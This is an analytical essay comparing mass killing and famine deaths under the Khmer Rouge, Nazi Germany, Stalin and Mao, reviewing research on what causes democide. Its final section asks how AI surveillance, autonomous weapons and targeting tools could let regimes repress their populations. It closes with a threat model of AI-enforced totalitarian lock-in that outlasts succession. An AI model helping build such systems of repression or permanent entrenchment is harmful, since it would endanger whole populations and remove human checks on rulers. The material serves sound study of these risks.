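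| Regime | Person-years (millions) | Deaths per 1,000 a year, with famine | Deaths per 1,000 a year, without famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | 27 | 71 | 41 |
| Nazi Germany | 1,600 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 4,080 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| China under Mao | 18,900 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last column again counts only violent deaths for Cambodia but includes the people whom the Nazis starved. Gerlach blames German policy directly for famines that killed a million people, mostly in cities. Excluding those deaths would lower the Nazi rate to 7.5.

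Cambodia had the highest annual death rate by a wide margin on any reasonable estimate. Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror* reports that Pol Pot himself put the deaths at 800,000. Even that figure gives a rate of 30 deaths per 1,000 people a year, almost four times the Nazi rate.

China has the highest death toll only because of the famine. If famine deaths are excluded, Nazi Germany has the highest toll and China falls to third, behind the Soviet Union. Mao's rate drops by almost nine-tenths, and Stalin's by about two-thirds.

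Rummel's own death rates rank the regimes differently. He gives 81.6 deaths per 1,000 people a year for the Khmer Rouge, 4.2 for the Soviet Union from 1917 to 1987, 1.2 for communist China and 0.9 for Nazi Germany. Germany comes last because he counts only its German victims, whom he puts at 762,000, less than 5% of the people he believes the regime killed, and divides that number by the German population.

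His calculation describes the danger to Germans fairly well. Gerlach's lower estimate of about 500,000 German victims gives a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 a year, compared with about 18 for foreigners under occupation. The rate for Jews was far higher. The regime and its allies killed over 80% of the Jews within their reach outside Germany, and about a third of German Jews, many of whom had emigrated before the war.

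The average death rate over a whole reign can also be far below the rate in its worst years. The Chinese famine killed about 9 people per 1,000 a year between 1958 and 1962, five times the average for Mao's rule. If two-thirds of the victims died in 1960, as in the official statistics, the rate that year was about 30 per 1,000. Long, quieter periods lower the average. If Mao's rule had ended in 1962, its average would have been about 4 per 1,000 a year, more than twice the figure in the table and higher than Stalin's.

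## Why some dictatorships kill millions and most do not

Rummel explained democide by arguing that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". He argued that the more arbitrarily a government can act, the more likely it is to kill its own people, and that democracy protects them because voters, courts and a free press restrain their rulers. The broad record supports him, since totalitarian regimes caused about 60% of the deaths in the largest episodes of mass violence since 1800. But most dictators rule without serious restraint, and very few have killed a million people.

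Rummel tested his own thesis in a 1995 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, although Harff writes that she knows of no such test. He compared regimes across the century and found that a government's degree of control over society explained its killing better than ethnic diversity or economic development did. He used his own death tolls, and their errors exaggerate this pattern but do not create it. Later researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of what makes a government try to destroy a whole group when its country is already in crisis.

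### Six risk factors for genocide and politicide

Harff's 2003 study covers 126 "state failures" that began between 1955 and 1997, meaning civil wars, ethnic wars and violent or disruptive changes of regime. Genocide or politicide began during 35 of them. She left out stable countries because comparing Rwanda with Canada would reveal little about why some crises lead to mass murder. The restriction excludes only one episode on her list, Syria's attack on the Muslim Brotherhood in 1981–82, which began outside a recorded state failure.

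She then estimated how much each of six conditions, measured a year before the killing began, multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| Risk factor | Odds multiplied by | Probability with this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, rather than partial or full democracy | 3.50 | 9.0% |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 | 9.0% |
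| Little foreign trade | 2.58 | 7.0% |
| Ruling elite from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 6.9% |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 | 6.9% |
| Severe upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 | 4.7% |

A state in crisis with none of these factors had a 2.8% chance of genocide or politicide, which is the same as odds of 0.029. The effects multiply, so for a state with all six:

0.029 × 3.50 × 3.39 × 2.58 × 2.56 × 2.55 × 1.70 ≈ 9.8

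Odds of 9.8 correspond to a probability of 91%, close to Harff's own figure of 90%. Autocracy is the largest single factor, but an autocracy in crisis with no other risk factor had only about a 9% chance of committing genocide or politicide. By the same arithmetic, a partial democracy with the other five factors would have had a risk of about 74%.

The model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide and 66 of the 91 that did not. Almost half of the 51 crises it flagged as dangerous were therefore false alarms. Harff also tested the model on the cases she had used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, tested it on more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. He also questioned two of the risk factors, earlier genocide and a minority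 elite. The evidence for exclusionary ideology was already weaker than the evidence for autocracy, falling just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

*Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949—87* (2009) compares Rummel's data with Harff's and reports that autocracies, especially communist ones, stand out much more clearly in Rummel's. One likely reason is that Rummel's measure, democide, also includes deaths in camps and famines.

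Harff's model also gives every episode the same weight, whether the government killed a few thousand people or, as in Cambodia, almost two million. It estimates whether killing will start, while Rummel's thesis is mainly about how many people die. Her data exclude most of the deaths under Stalin, Hitler and Mao, because they happened before 1955 or in the Chinese famine, which she does not count.

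### Civil wars, guerrillas and revolutionary leaders

Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, challenged Rummel more directly. He argued that an opening in the political system, such as a civil war or the sudden fall of a government, is a better predictor of genocide and politicide than the concentration of power, and indeed the best one. Civil war was the most consistent predictor in his tests. After an abrupt change of power, new leaders have rivals to fear and an opportunity to get rid of them. This account fits the Khmer Rouge well, who began executing the old government's soldiers and officials as soon as they had won the civil war.

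Governments also kill civilians as a way of fighting wars. Guerrillas rely on villagers for food, shelter and information, and an army that cannot find the guerrillas may attack the villagers instead. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found mass killing significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. The risk was much greater when local people actively supported the guerrillas or when the insurgency seriously threatened the regime.

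*Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) reports that governments intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of the major uprisings against them. Mass killings were least likely when the uprising was nonviolent, received no material aid from abroad and persuaded soldiers to change sides. Part of the link between defections and fewer mass killings may exist because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that is already too weak to carry out a massacre.

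Threats of this kind explain much of the killing in Guatemala or Sudan, but they explain the largest cases less well. The Jews of Europe posed no military threat to Germany, and the kulaks had no army. Stalin had about 680,000 people shot in peacetime, after he had defeated every serious rival.

*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) explains these cases better. Kim studied 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and compared leaders who had led a revolution with those who took power by normal procedures or in an ordinary coup. Revolutionary leaders governed in only 13% of the years he studied but began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides. After allowing for war, instability, income and type of government, he estimated their risk of starting one at 1.3% a year, compared with 0.3% for other leaders. If those risks stayed constant, a revolutionary leader would have about a 23% chance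 of starting one over twenty years in power, and any other leader about 6%. Leaders who came to power in coups were not clearly more likely to start one than those who came to power by normal procedures.

Kim gives several reasons. Revolutionaries want to remake society, which creates large groups of losers whom they may see as enemies. They have already taken great risks and succeeded, often through violence. They tend to have a disciplined party and a loyal army, so they have less reason to fear that their men will refuse an order to kill. The danger of mass killing falls after the first years but then rises again, and it was still high among leaders who had been in power for ten to twenty-five years. Mao, for example, began the Cultural Revolution in his seventeenth year in power.

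Only revolutionary leaders with exclusionary ideologies, about half of the total, had a clearly higher risk. Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. She includes strict Marxism-Leninism, rigid anti-communism, doctrines of ethnic superiority and some forms of religious rule. Such beliefs can lead a government to kill people who pose no threat to it, as the Khmer Rouge killed the Cham.

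Harff concludes that a regime's power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Unchecked power lets a ruler kill on a large scale, but the reason has to come from a war, a threat or an ideology. She attributes the largest death tolls, including those of all four regimes, to attempts to remake society by force. Ideology is not enough by itself either. She classes the ideologies of East Germany and Saudi Arabia as exclusionary, but neither country appears on her list of genocides and politicides.

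Her distinction helps explain why killing starts, but she understates how much power affects its scale. Stalin and Mao could starve millions of peasants because the state controlled the harvest. Both men had taken that control for ideological reasons, so in the worst cases power and ideology grew together, and no statistical study can cleanly separate their effects.

### How much democracy it takes

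Even if unchecked power is what permits mass killing, the evidence suggests that adding only a few checks does not help. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, studied the years 1976 to 1996 and found that below a certain level of democracy, differences in democracy had no effect on repression. Above that level, repression fell roughly in proportion as democracy increased.

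*Thinking Inside the Box*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, compares countries' scores on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 with their records on political imprisonment, torture and killing five years later. Researchers usually call a country democratic at 0.8, but only countries at the very top of the scale had reliably better records. Competition between several parties mattered most, though it helped only where other reforms were already in place. Holding elections without real competition and limits on the executive could make abuses worse.

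Armstrong and Davenport, in *Peace by Piece*, tested Rummel's account of how democracy restrains rulers. Rummel distinguished three restraints: the power to punish leaders, for example by voting them out; institutions that block their decisions; and habits of negotiation and compromise. He expected the habits to matter most, but across 144 countries the blocking institutions had the stronger effect. Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Armstrong and Davenport found that political competition was the most important element and that no institution achieved much alone.

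The transition to democracy can be dangerous. In a study of 137 countries, *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport found that democracy generally reduced repression but that democratisation tended to increase it, especially restrictions on political activity. Harff argues that failed attempts at democratisation contributed to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi. She also notes that partial democracies, particularly poor ones, are more likely than autocracies to fall into the kind of crisis in which genocide occurs, while full democracies rarely do.

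These findings count against the idea that each reduction in a government's power makes it a little less deadly. But they come mostly from everyday repression after 1976, the year Mao died, so they are weak evidence about the difference between a totalitarian regime and an ordinary dictatorship. The Soviet Union changed from the first to the second after Stalin's death, while remaining at the bottom of any scale of democracy.

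### Quiet dictatorships and violent democracies

Rummel's thesis does not easily explain long-lived dictatorships that kill few people. Harff cites Uzbekistan and Saudi Arabia, one of the most authoritarian states in the world, where executions number only in the hundreds. The later Soviet Union is a stronger example because it kept Stalin's party, secret police and official ideology.

Two things had changed. No later Soviet leader had Stalin's personal power, and in 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office without violence. The party had also finished its war on peasants, priests and other supposed class enemies, so it had less reason to kill. A defender of Rummel would stress the limits on the leader's power, Harff would stress the weaker motive, and the Soviet record fits both explanations. The record abroad was much worse. Harff estimates that 1.8 million people died in the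 politicide in Afghanistan from 1978 to 1992. For most of that period, Soviet troops or the communist government they supported were fighting a rebellion.

Elected governments have also committed massacres. In 1989 the Sri Lankan government was close to being defeated by the JVP, a Marxist movement from the country's Sinhalese majority. The JVP had refused to negotiate. The government let the army act as it chose, and death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people, many of them young men from poor villages that supported the movement. The killing stopped in January 1990, once the JVP's leaders were dead. This case closely fits the guerrilla-war explanation but not Rummel's. The toll was still a small fraction of those under the four regimes.

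Democracies have much worse records against people who cannot vote in their elections. *Restraint or Propellant*, a study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, finds that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians. In nineteenth-century Australia and the United States, democratic institutions for white settlers coexisted with the destruction of indigenous peoples. *Civilized Barbarism* points out that most statistical research leaves out colonial wars. Harff excluded a massacre in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola was then a Portuguese colony. Studies with these gaps can show only that democracies seldom massacre their own citizens.

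### Democracy, empire and famine

Famine accounts for almost two-thirds of the deaths under the four regimes, so what prevents famine matters at least as much as what prevents massacres. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He observed that famines seldom threaten more than a tenth of a country's people, so a government can usually prevent one at a modest cost by giving the poorest people jobs or money to buy food. Leaders who must win elections have a strong reason to prevent famine, and a free press warns them in time.

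Sen mainly compared India with China. India had repeated famines under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence in 1947, although it remained very poor for decades. China's famine came under a government that faced neither elections nor a free press. Most democracies are wealthy, but India's record shows that wealth alone does not explain Sen's pattern.

Colonial famines are hard to reconcile with Rummel's argument but fit Sen's quite well. Britain had an elected parliament in 1943, when between two and three million people died of hunger and disease in Bengal. War had cut off rice from Burma and driven up prices, and the colonial authorities had removed boats and rice from coastal areas to keep them from the Japanese. The cabinet in London refused most of the requests for ships to bring in grain. Bengal had its own elected ministry, but few people could vote for it,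 and the starving could not vote out the cabinet in London. Press coverage did help, and relief increased after *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, defied official pressure and published photographs of the dying.

It is harder to say whether the Bengal famine was democide. The authorities did not intend it, but they knew that people were starving and gave the war priority, so there is a case that they showed reckless disregard. The argument is stronger for the famine of 1876–78, which killed millions. The government of India allowed grain exports to continue and cut rations for people on relief work to near-starvation levels.

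Sen's claim depends heavily on the word "functioning". Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when perhaps 250,000 people starved in the south during a civil war in which militias allied with the army raided villages and stole cattle. The claim becomes harder to disprove if a democracy at war with part of its own population does not count as functioning. Democracy is also not the only way to prevent famine. British officials in India drew up relief rules in the 1880s that worked fairly well when they applied them, and China has had no famine since 1962.

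Elections also do much less to reduce ordinary hunger, which produces no dramatic photographs. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that with China's lower death rate, India would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths a year in the 1980s. At that rate, India had more excess deaths every eight years than China had in its whole famine.

North Korea's famine supports both Sen's and Rummel's arguments. The country's rulers have allowed no opposition or independent press since 1948, and in the mid-1990s, after the loss of Soviet aid and severe floods, the state's food distribution system collapsed. The government gave priority to the army and the capital, restricted foreign aid workers and punished people who travelled in search of food. Estimates of two to three million or more deaths rely heavily on refugees from the worst-hit provinces. Demographers using census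 data have found lower numbers, and most serious estimates now lie between 240,000 and one million, or roughly 1 to 5% of the population.

A stable totalitarian state can cause mass death without a civil war, a revolution or a campaign to destroy a particular group. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2014 that North Korea's authorities had committed crimes against humanity, partly through decisions that knowingly prolonged starvation. The commission estimated that political prison camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people and that hundreds of thousands had died in them over five decades. North Korea is not on Harff's list. Its worst famine came under Kim Jong Il, who had inherited power from his father, so he would not have stood out in the research on revolutionary leaders either.

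### From terror to manipulation

Most dictatorships today look little like North Korea. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and *Spin Dictators* (2022) that the typical dictator has moved from ruling by fear to managing what people believe. These leaders hold elections and tolerate a few critical newspapers, but they buy or quietly intimidate most of the media and present themselves as competent managers. They would rather jail an opponent for tax fraud than shoot him, because open violence suggests that they have lost control.

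Guriev and Treisman grouped dictators who had lasted at least five years by the decade in which they took power. The share whose governments killed more than ten political opponents a year was highest among those who took power in the 1980s and about half as large among those who took power in the 2000s. Mass political imprisonment also declined. They suggest that violence became more damaging to the dictators who used it as populations grew more educated and economies more open to the world, and that the end of the Cold War reduced foreign support for brutal allies.

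This is good evidence that the average dictator has become less violent, but weaker evidence about the risk of a very large death toll. A few regimes caused most of the deaths in the twentieth century, so one return to the old methods could outweigh dozens of milder governments. Dictators who manipulate information still have police and armies. Bashar al-Assad inherited power in Syria in 2000 with a reputation as a moderniser. The United Nations estimates that more than 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war that followed the 2011 uprising, and his government killed many of them. Vladimir Putin was one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples of a manipulator until he invaded Ukraine and greatly increased repression at home.

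The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 244,600 deaths in conflict in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide in 1994, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). It counted 65 active conflicts, and the number between states doubled from the year before to eight. The death toll includes soldiers and people killed by rebels, so it is not a measure of democide. It is also lower than the number of people the Soviet police shot in an average year of the Great Terror, about 340,000. However, Uppsala's figure is too low because its counting rules are cautious and it excludes famine.

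Groups other than recognised governments committed some of the worst recent massacres. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur. They killed more than 6,000 people in about three days, according to a UN human rights office report covered in OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reports that the fighters executed boys and men under 50 whom they accused of helping the army, often because they belonged to non-Arab groups such as the Zaghawa. These deaths would probably count as democide under Rummel's broad definition of government.

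The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs to identify countries at risk, uses a narrower definition. Its statistical forecasts cover only killing by a state's own forces or allied militias inside the country, so they exclude the killings in El Fasher and those of Ukrainian civilians by Russian troops. This limit is practical, because a country's internal conditions are poor predictors of what a foreign army will do there. But it would also exclude most of the people Nazi Germany killed.

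## What AI would change in how a regime kills, rules and ends

Even the most powerful dictators of the twentieth century needed men who would kill on command, police who could find their opponents, officials who would report the truth, and subjects who would farm, fight and pay taxes. They also faced the danger that a foreign army, a revolt or their own death would end the regime. AI could weaken all five of these limits. Weakening them would not always raise the death toll, because some of them made regimes kill more, as when police who could not identify their enemies shot whole categories of people.

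Governments already use AI to watch people and to choose targets in war, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Nobody has yet observed an army or an economy that runs without people, so arguments about them are conjecture.

### The people who do the killing

The four regimes rarely ran short of killers. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander let his men opt out of shooting the Jews of a Polish village in July 1942. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 opted out at once, though others later found ways to avoid shooting.

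Refusal has mattered more when rulers have ordered their forces to fire on crowds of their compatriots. The political scientist Sheena Greitens explains in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that security forces can bring down a dictator by balking at a crackdown. She writes that their willingness to repress helped decide the fate of the Soviet Union in 1991 and of the governments of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011.

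Rulers have long tried to solve this problem by sending in outsiders. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they would be policing. It suggests that autonomous weapons would serve the same purpose on a larger scale and be harder to bribe.

In January 2026, during the country's largest protests since 1979, Iran's government still relied on people to shoot protesters, and it evidently found enough who were willing. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The UN's special rapporteur on Iran received numerous accounts of forces firing from elevated positions and aiming at heads and chests, according to the human rights agency HRANA. A British government bulletin,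 *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives estimates of about 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think the toll may have exceeded 30,000. One rights agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091.

There is no public record of a government using autonomous weapons to massacre its own population. So far, AI has mainly reduced the work of choosing whom to attack. Lavender, a system that the Israeli army has used in Gaza, marks people as suspected militants. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said that analysts check every target. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania,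 Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Lavender with five other government systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism*, the paper found that Lavender left soldiers free to act on its recommendations without much human review.

In China, AI has begun to change the size and make-up of the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition software, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

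Replacing soldiers and police with machines would make mass killing easier mainly for rulers whose own forces might refuse to do it. It would make less difference to a government attacking a minority that its soldiers already despise. Automation might also prevent some deaths. Soviet police chiefs asked for higher execution quotas, and Chinese officials took too much grain, partly to protect or advance their careers. Machines would not have that motive, though the officials who set their targets still would. On balance, automation would make mass death more likely, because refusal is one of the few checks that remain after a ruler has decided to kill.

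### Arrests instead of terror

Military rulers in Argentina killed 1,280 people a year, while those in Brazil killed 18. Greitens explains such differences largely by how dictators organise their police. A dictator has to guard against both a coup and a popular uprising, and the two defences conflict. To prevent a coup, he splits his security forces into rival agencies and fills them with members of a trusted group. Rival agencies gather and analyse information badly, and officers from a narrow group have few contacts outside it, so such forces cannot easily tell dangerous opponents from harmless people. They also have social and professional reasons to be harsh.

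To prevent an uprising, a dictator needs a single agency that recruits widely and has informants everywhere. Such an agency can find organisers early and then watch, intimidate or arrest them, which requires much less violence. Under military rule, Chile had competing agencies until 1977 and a coordinated one afterwards, and the violence was worst in the early years.

Greitens also calculated how many people various regimes had for each member of their internal security staff.

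| Regime | People per member of staff | Including informants |
|---|---|---|
| Chad under Habré, 1982–90 | 10,000 | – |
| Soviet Union | 5,830 | – |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 5,090 | – |
| Nazi Germany (Gestapo, about 1940) | 2,000 | – |
| Philippines under Marcos, 1980s | 1,120 | – |
| East Germany | 166 | 67 |
| Taiwan | 132 | – |
| North Korea | 124 | 40 (in 2012) |

The Soviet and Nazi police were thinly spread, while East Germany watched its people closely and killed few of them. But North Korea has the densest network in the table, and it has had a famine and deadly prison camps. Close surveillance lets a regime kill selectively but gives it no reason to. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret police organizations and state repression*, also note that recent studies of security institutions give only mixed support to the common belief that secret police increase state violence.

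Information does not protect people whom a regime wants to destroy because of who they are. Better records of who was Jewish helped the Nazis kill more people, and Sania and colleagues cite the regime's use of IBM technology to organise the genocide.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, applies the argument about information to digital surveillance. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people with mild grievances will spend money on public services for everyone to keep the moderates from joining the opposition. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the dictator can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

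Xu could test this because China built its police surveillance system, the Golden Shield, in stages. Between 2008 and 2012, China completed street-camera networks in about 660 pilot counties and districts. Xu compared the change in the number of political prisoners there with the change elsewhere. He found an increase of about 0.1 prisoners per county a year, against an average of 0.13, and describes this as almost a doubling. An earlier stage of the project had raised local public security spending by 4–12%, while welfare spending grew more slowly than in other counties.

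The increase is small in absolute terms, about 63 more political prisoners a year across 660 counties, though the database contains only known cases. The difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras.

These results show surveillance leading to targeted arrests, but not replacing mass terror. Xu's theory covers stable dictatorships, which seldom use mass terror, so people in the pilot counties got more arrests and fewer services with no reduction in mass terror to offset them. Xu cites a more relevant case, communist Bulgaria, where mass repression gave way to surveillance and selective arrests as the security service learned more about individuals.

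Facial recognition also appears to reduce protest. Beraja and colleagues combined records of police purchases with news reports of unrest across China. Police buy more of the technology after protests, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused them. To avoid this problem, the economists looked at how weather affected unrest. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in the country, certain weather conditions make local unrest more likely, but this effect was weaker where the police already had more AI. Each standard deviation of additional AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by about half when combined with high-resolution cameras.

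Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI that other government departments bought. This suggests that policing, rather than better local government in general, suppressed the unrest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, not deaths, and they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Language models can extend surveillance from faces to text. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus project, which detects restricted material online automatically, suppresses it and monitors the people who share it.

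China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, shows that surveillance of individuals can also lead to mass repression. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, another of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied, combines personal data from many sources and flags people for investigation. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The police had detailed information about individuals but still treated much of the Uyghur population as suspect. Nobody outside the government knows how many Uyghurs have died in custody.

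### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising a known suspect, but they doubt that it can find unknown opponents in a whole population, because real opponents are so rare. Suppose that 100 people in a million are a genuine threat, and that the software has the same error rate for them as for everyone else.

| Error rate | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged |
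|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

At 99% accuracy, only about one in a hundred of the people flagged is a real opponent. The police must either ignore most of the alarms or waste time and anger the public by pursuing them. A stricter threshold would spare innocent people but miss more opponents. The table shows that better accuracy changes this arithmetic a great deal, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change it. Their other objection is harder to overcome. People who know that the police are watching will use coded language, change their routes or leave their phones at home, so software trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate.

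False alarms restrain a government only if it minds punishing innocent people. In a country of 170 million, roughly the population of the Soviet Union under Stalin, an error rate of 1% would flag 1.7 million innocent people, two and a half times the number the Soviet police shot in 1937–38. A ruler who thought like Stalin could treat the list as a quota and punish everyone on it.

Better information therefore makes mass death less likely under a ruler who mainly wants to avoid unrest, and more likely under one who wants to eliminate a group. It also does not prevent a massacre once surveillance has failed. Iran installed street cameras to detect women without headscarves, and Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) reports that a UN fact-finding mission condemned the government's use of apps for repression. Many women kept defying the dress code. When millions of people joined the protests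 of January 2026, the government resorted to mass shooting.

### What rulers know

Most of the four regimes' victims died in famines, so accurate harvest reports might have saved more lives than any change in policing. Analysts can now estimate crop yields from satellite images without asking local officials. In 1958 such estimates would have exposed the inflated harvest reports from China's provinces. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of how automation might affect democracy, argues more generally that AI could remove one of the main weaknesses of autocracies. The Soviet Union planned badly partly because it could not process enough information centrally, which AI might be able to do.

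Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers who use AI to keep receiving false information, because the data still come from people with reasons to distort them. Local officials hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Citizens pretend to be loyal, and companies that sell surveillance software have reasons to overstate its accuracy. A model trained on such data would repeat the errors in a form that looks objective, and leaders might trust it more than they would trust a nervous official.

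China's pandemic health codes gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, when people who had lost access to their savings in Henan province tried to travel there to protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. Anyone relying on the codes would have seen the protesters as a health risk.

Censorship could distort an AI adviser too. Since 2022 the Chinese government has required large platforms that can influence public opinion to register their algorithms, and its rules for generative AI include human review of politically sensitive functions. A model developed under such rules might give leaders much the same answers as their subordinates do. This is conjecture, because there is little public evidence on how dictators use AI for advice.

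Accurate reports save lives only if the ruler acts on them. Mao knew that people were starving well before most of the victims died. Accurate measurement could even make a famine worse, because Chinese villages that hid grain from the state tended to survive better, and satellites and cameras would make grain harder to hide. AI would probably reduce the risk of a famine that the government does not want, provided that its measurements bypass local officials, but it would offer little protection against one that the government is prepared to accept.

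### Rulers who no longer need their people

Rulers have often treated people better when they needed them. German leaders somewhat improved conditions for Soviet prisoners of war once they realised they would need workers. Von Knebel argues that elites extended the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers, taxes to pay for wars and an educated workforce. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. If machines did the fighting and most of the work, elites would have less to gain from sharing power and more to lose from redistribution. The greatest danger for ordinary people might then be that elites no longer need them, rather than that elites exploit them.

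No country is close to this point. Von Knebel acknowledges that drones are unlikely to replace soldiers entirely in the near term and that AI development still depends on scarce skilled workers. The historical part of the argument is also open to dispute, because many other things changed when countries became democratic.

The need for workers did little to protect people under the four regimes. Stalin starved the peasants who grew his grain, the Nazis murdered Jews who could have worked, and the Khmer Rouge starved almost their entire labour force. The need for labour sometimes caused deaths, as in the Gulag and King Leopold's Congo. A ruler with enough robots would have no economic reason to run a labour camp.

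Oil already gives some governments an income that depends little on their citizens' work. The Gulf monarchies have remained authoritarian, but they provide their citizens with services instead of letting them starve. Von Knebel thinks autocracies with advanced AI might do the same, and that they could be the most stable of all because they would have popular support. The comparison is imperfect because the Gulf states still need soldiers, police and millions of foreign workers.

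Rulers might also still find it dangerous to neglect their people. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that robots could not secure mines or factories against a truly hostile population, so a ruler would still need people to accept his authority unless he killed or displaced almost everyone. That exception is hard to dismiss, because Nazi planners proposed to do just that in eastern Europe. Others expect autonomous weapons to spread to rebel groups within two decades, which, as von Knebel notes, would give rulers a new reason to keep their subjects content.

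A ruler who does not need his people has less reason to keep them alive but no new reason to kill them. In Harff's account, the reason to kill comes from a war, a threat or an ideology. Neglect is the more likely danger. A government that lost nothing when a region went hungry might not pay for relief, and a drought or an epidemic could then kill far more people than it does today.

### Defeat, revolt and succession

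*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, identifies three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. It argues that AI could counter each of them. Foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and Stalin's death ended the worst of Soviet repression. None of the four regimes fell to popular revolt while it was killing on a large scale.

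AI could protect a regime from foreign enemies by giving it better weapons, faster decisions and stronger cyberattacks, and this advantage might grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a one-year lead over rivals would be equivalent to a lead of at least ten years today. That forecast may be wrong, and rivals could copy or steal the technology. A regime can also deter invasion without dominating the world. Nuclear weapons already make North Korea very dangerous to attack, so AI would add less to the security of a nuclear-armed dictatorship than to that of one as weak as the Khmer Rouge.

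There is more evidence on resistance at home. In later research, Xu found that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics and is unobtrusive enough to expand without much opposition, according to a summary in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022). Tech Policy Press reports that Moscow police have used Sfera, the metro's facial-recognition payment system, to identify people who had joined earlier protests. The technology is also spreading. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became three times as likely to start exporting after winning police contracts in areas with recent unrest.

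The effects have limits. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to block. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules on 7 December, though it also detained some protesters.

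Surveillance seems better at preventing small protests than at stopping a very large one. When a large protest happens, the ruler has to choose between concessions, as in China, and violence, as in Iran. Automated forces would make violence the safer choice for him, because no soldiers could refuse orders or change sides.

AI might also remove the conflict that Greitens describes between preventing coups and watching the population. A ruler who could rely on automated forces would not have to divide his police against one another. By her reasoning, his regime would be better informed and might kill fewer people, but it would also be harder to overthrow. However, the engineers and officials who ran the system would be well placed to seize power themselves.

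Succession is the hardest limit to escape, and the proposed solution is the most speculative. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes a government that would record its goals digitally, store many copies in different places, and keep them identical using error correction, which repairs damaged data. AI systems at least as capable as people would then run the army, the police and the administration according to those goals. If one system began to behave differently, others could compare it with the stored original and replace it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside power was strong enough to disrupt it.

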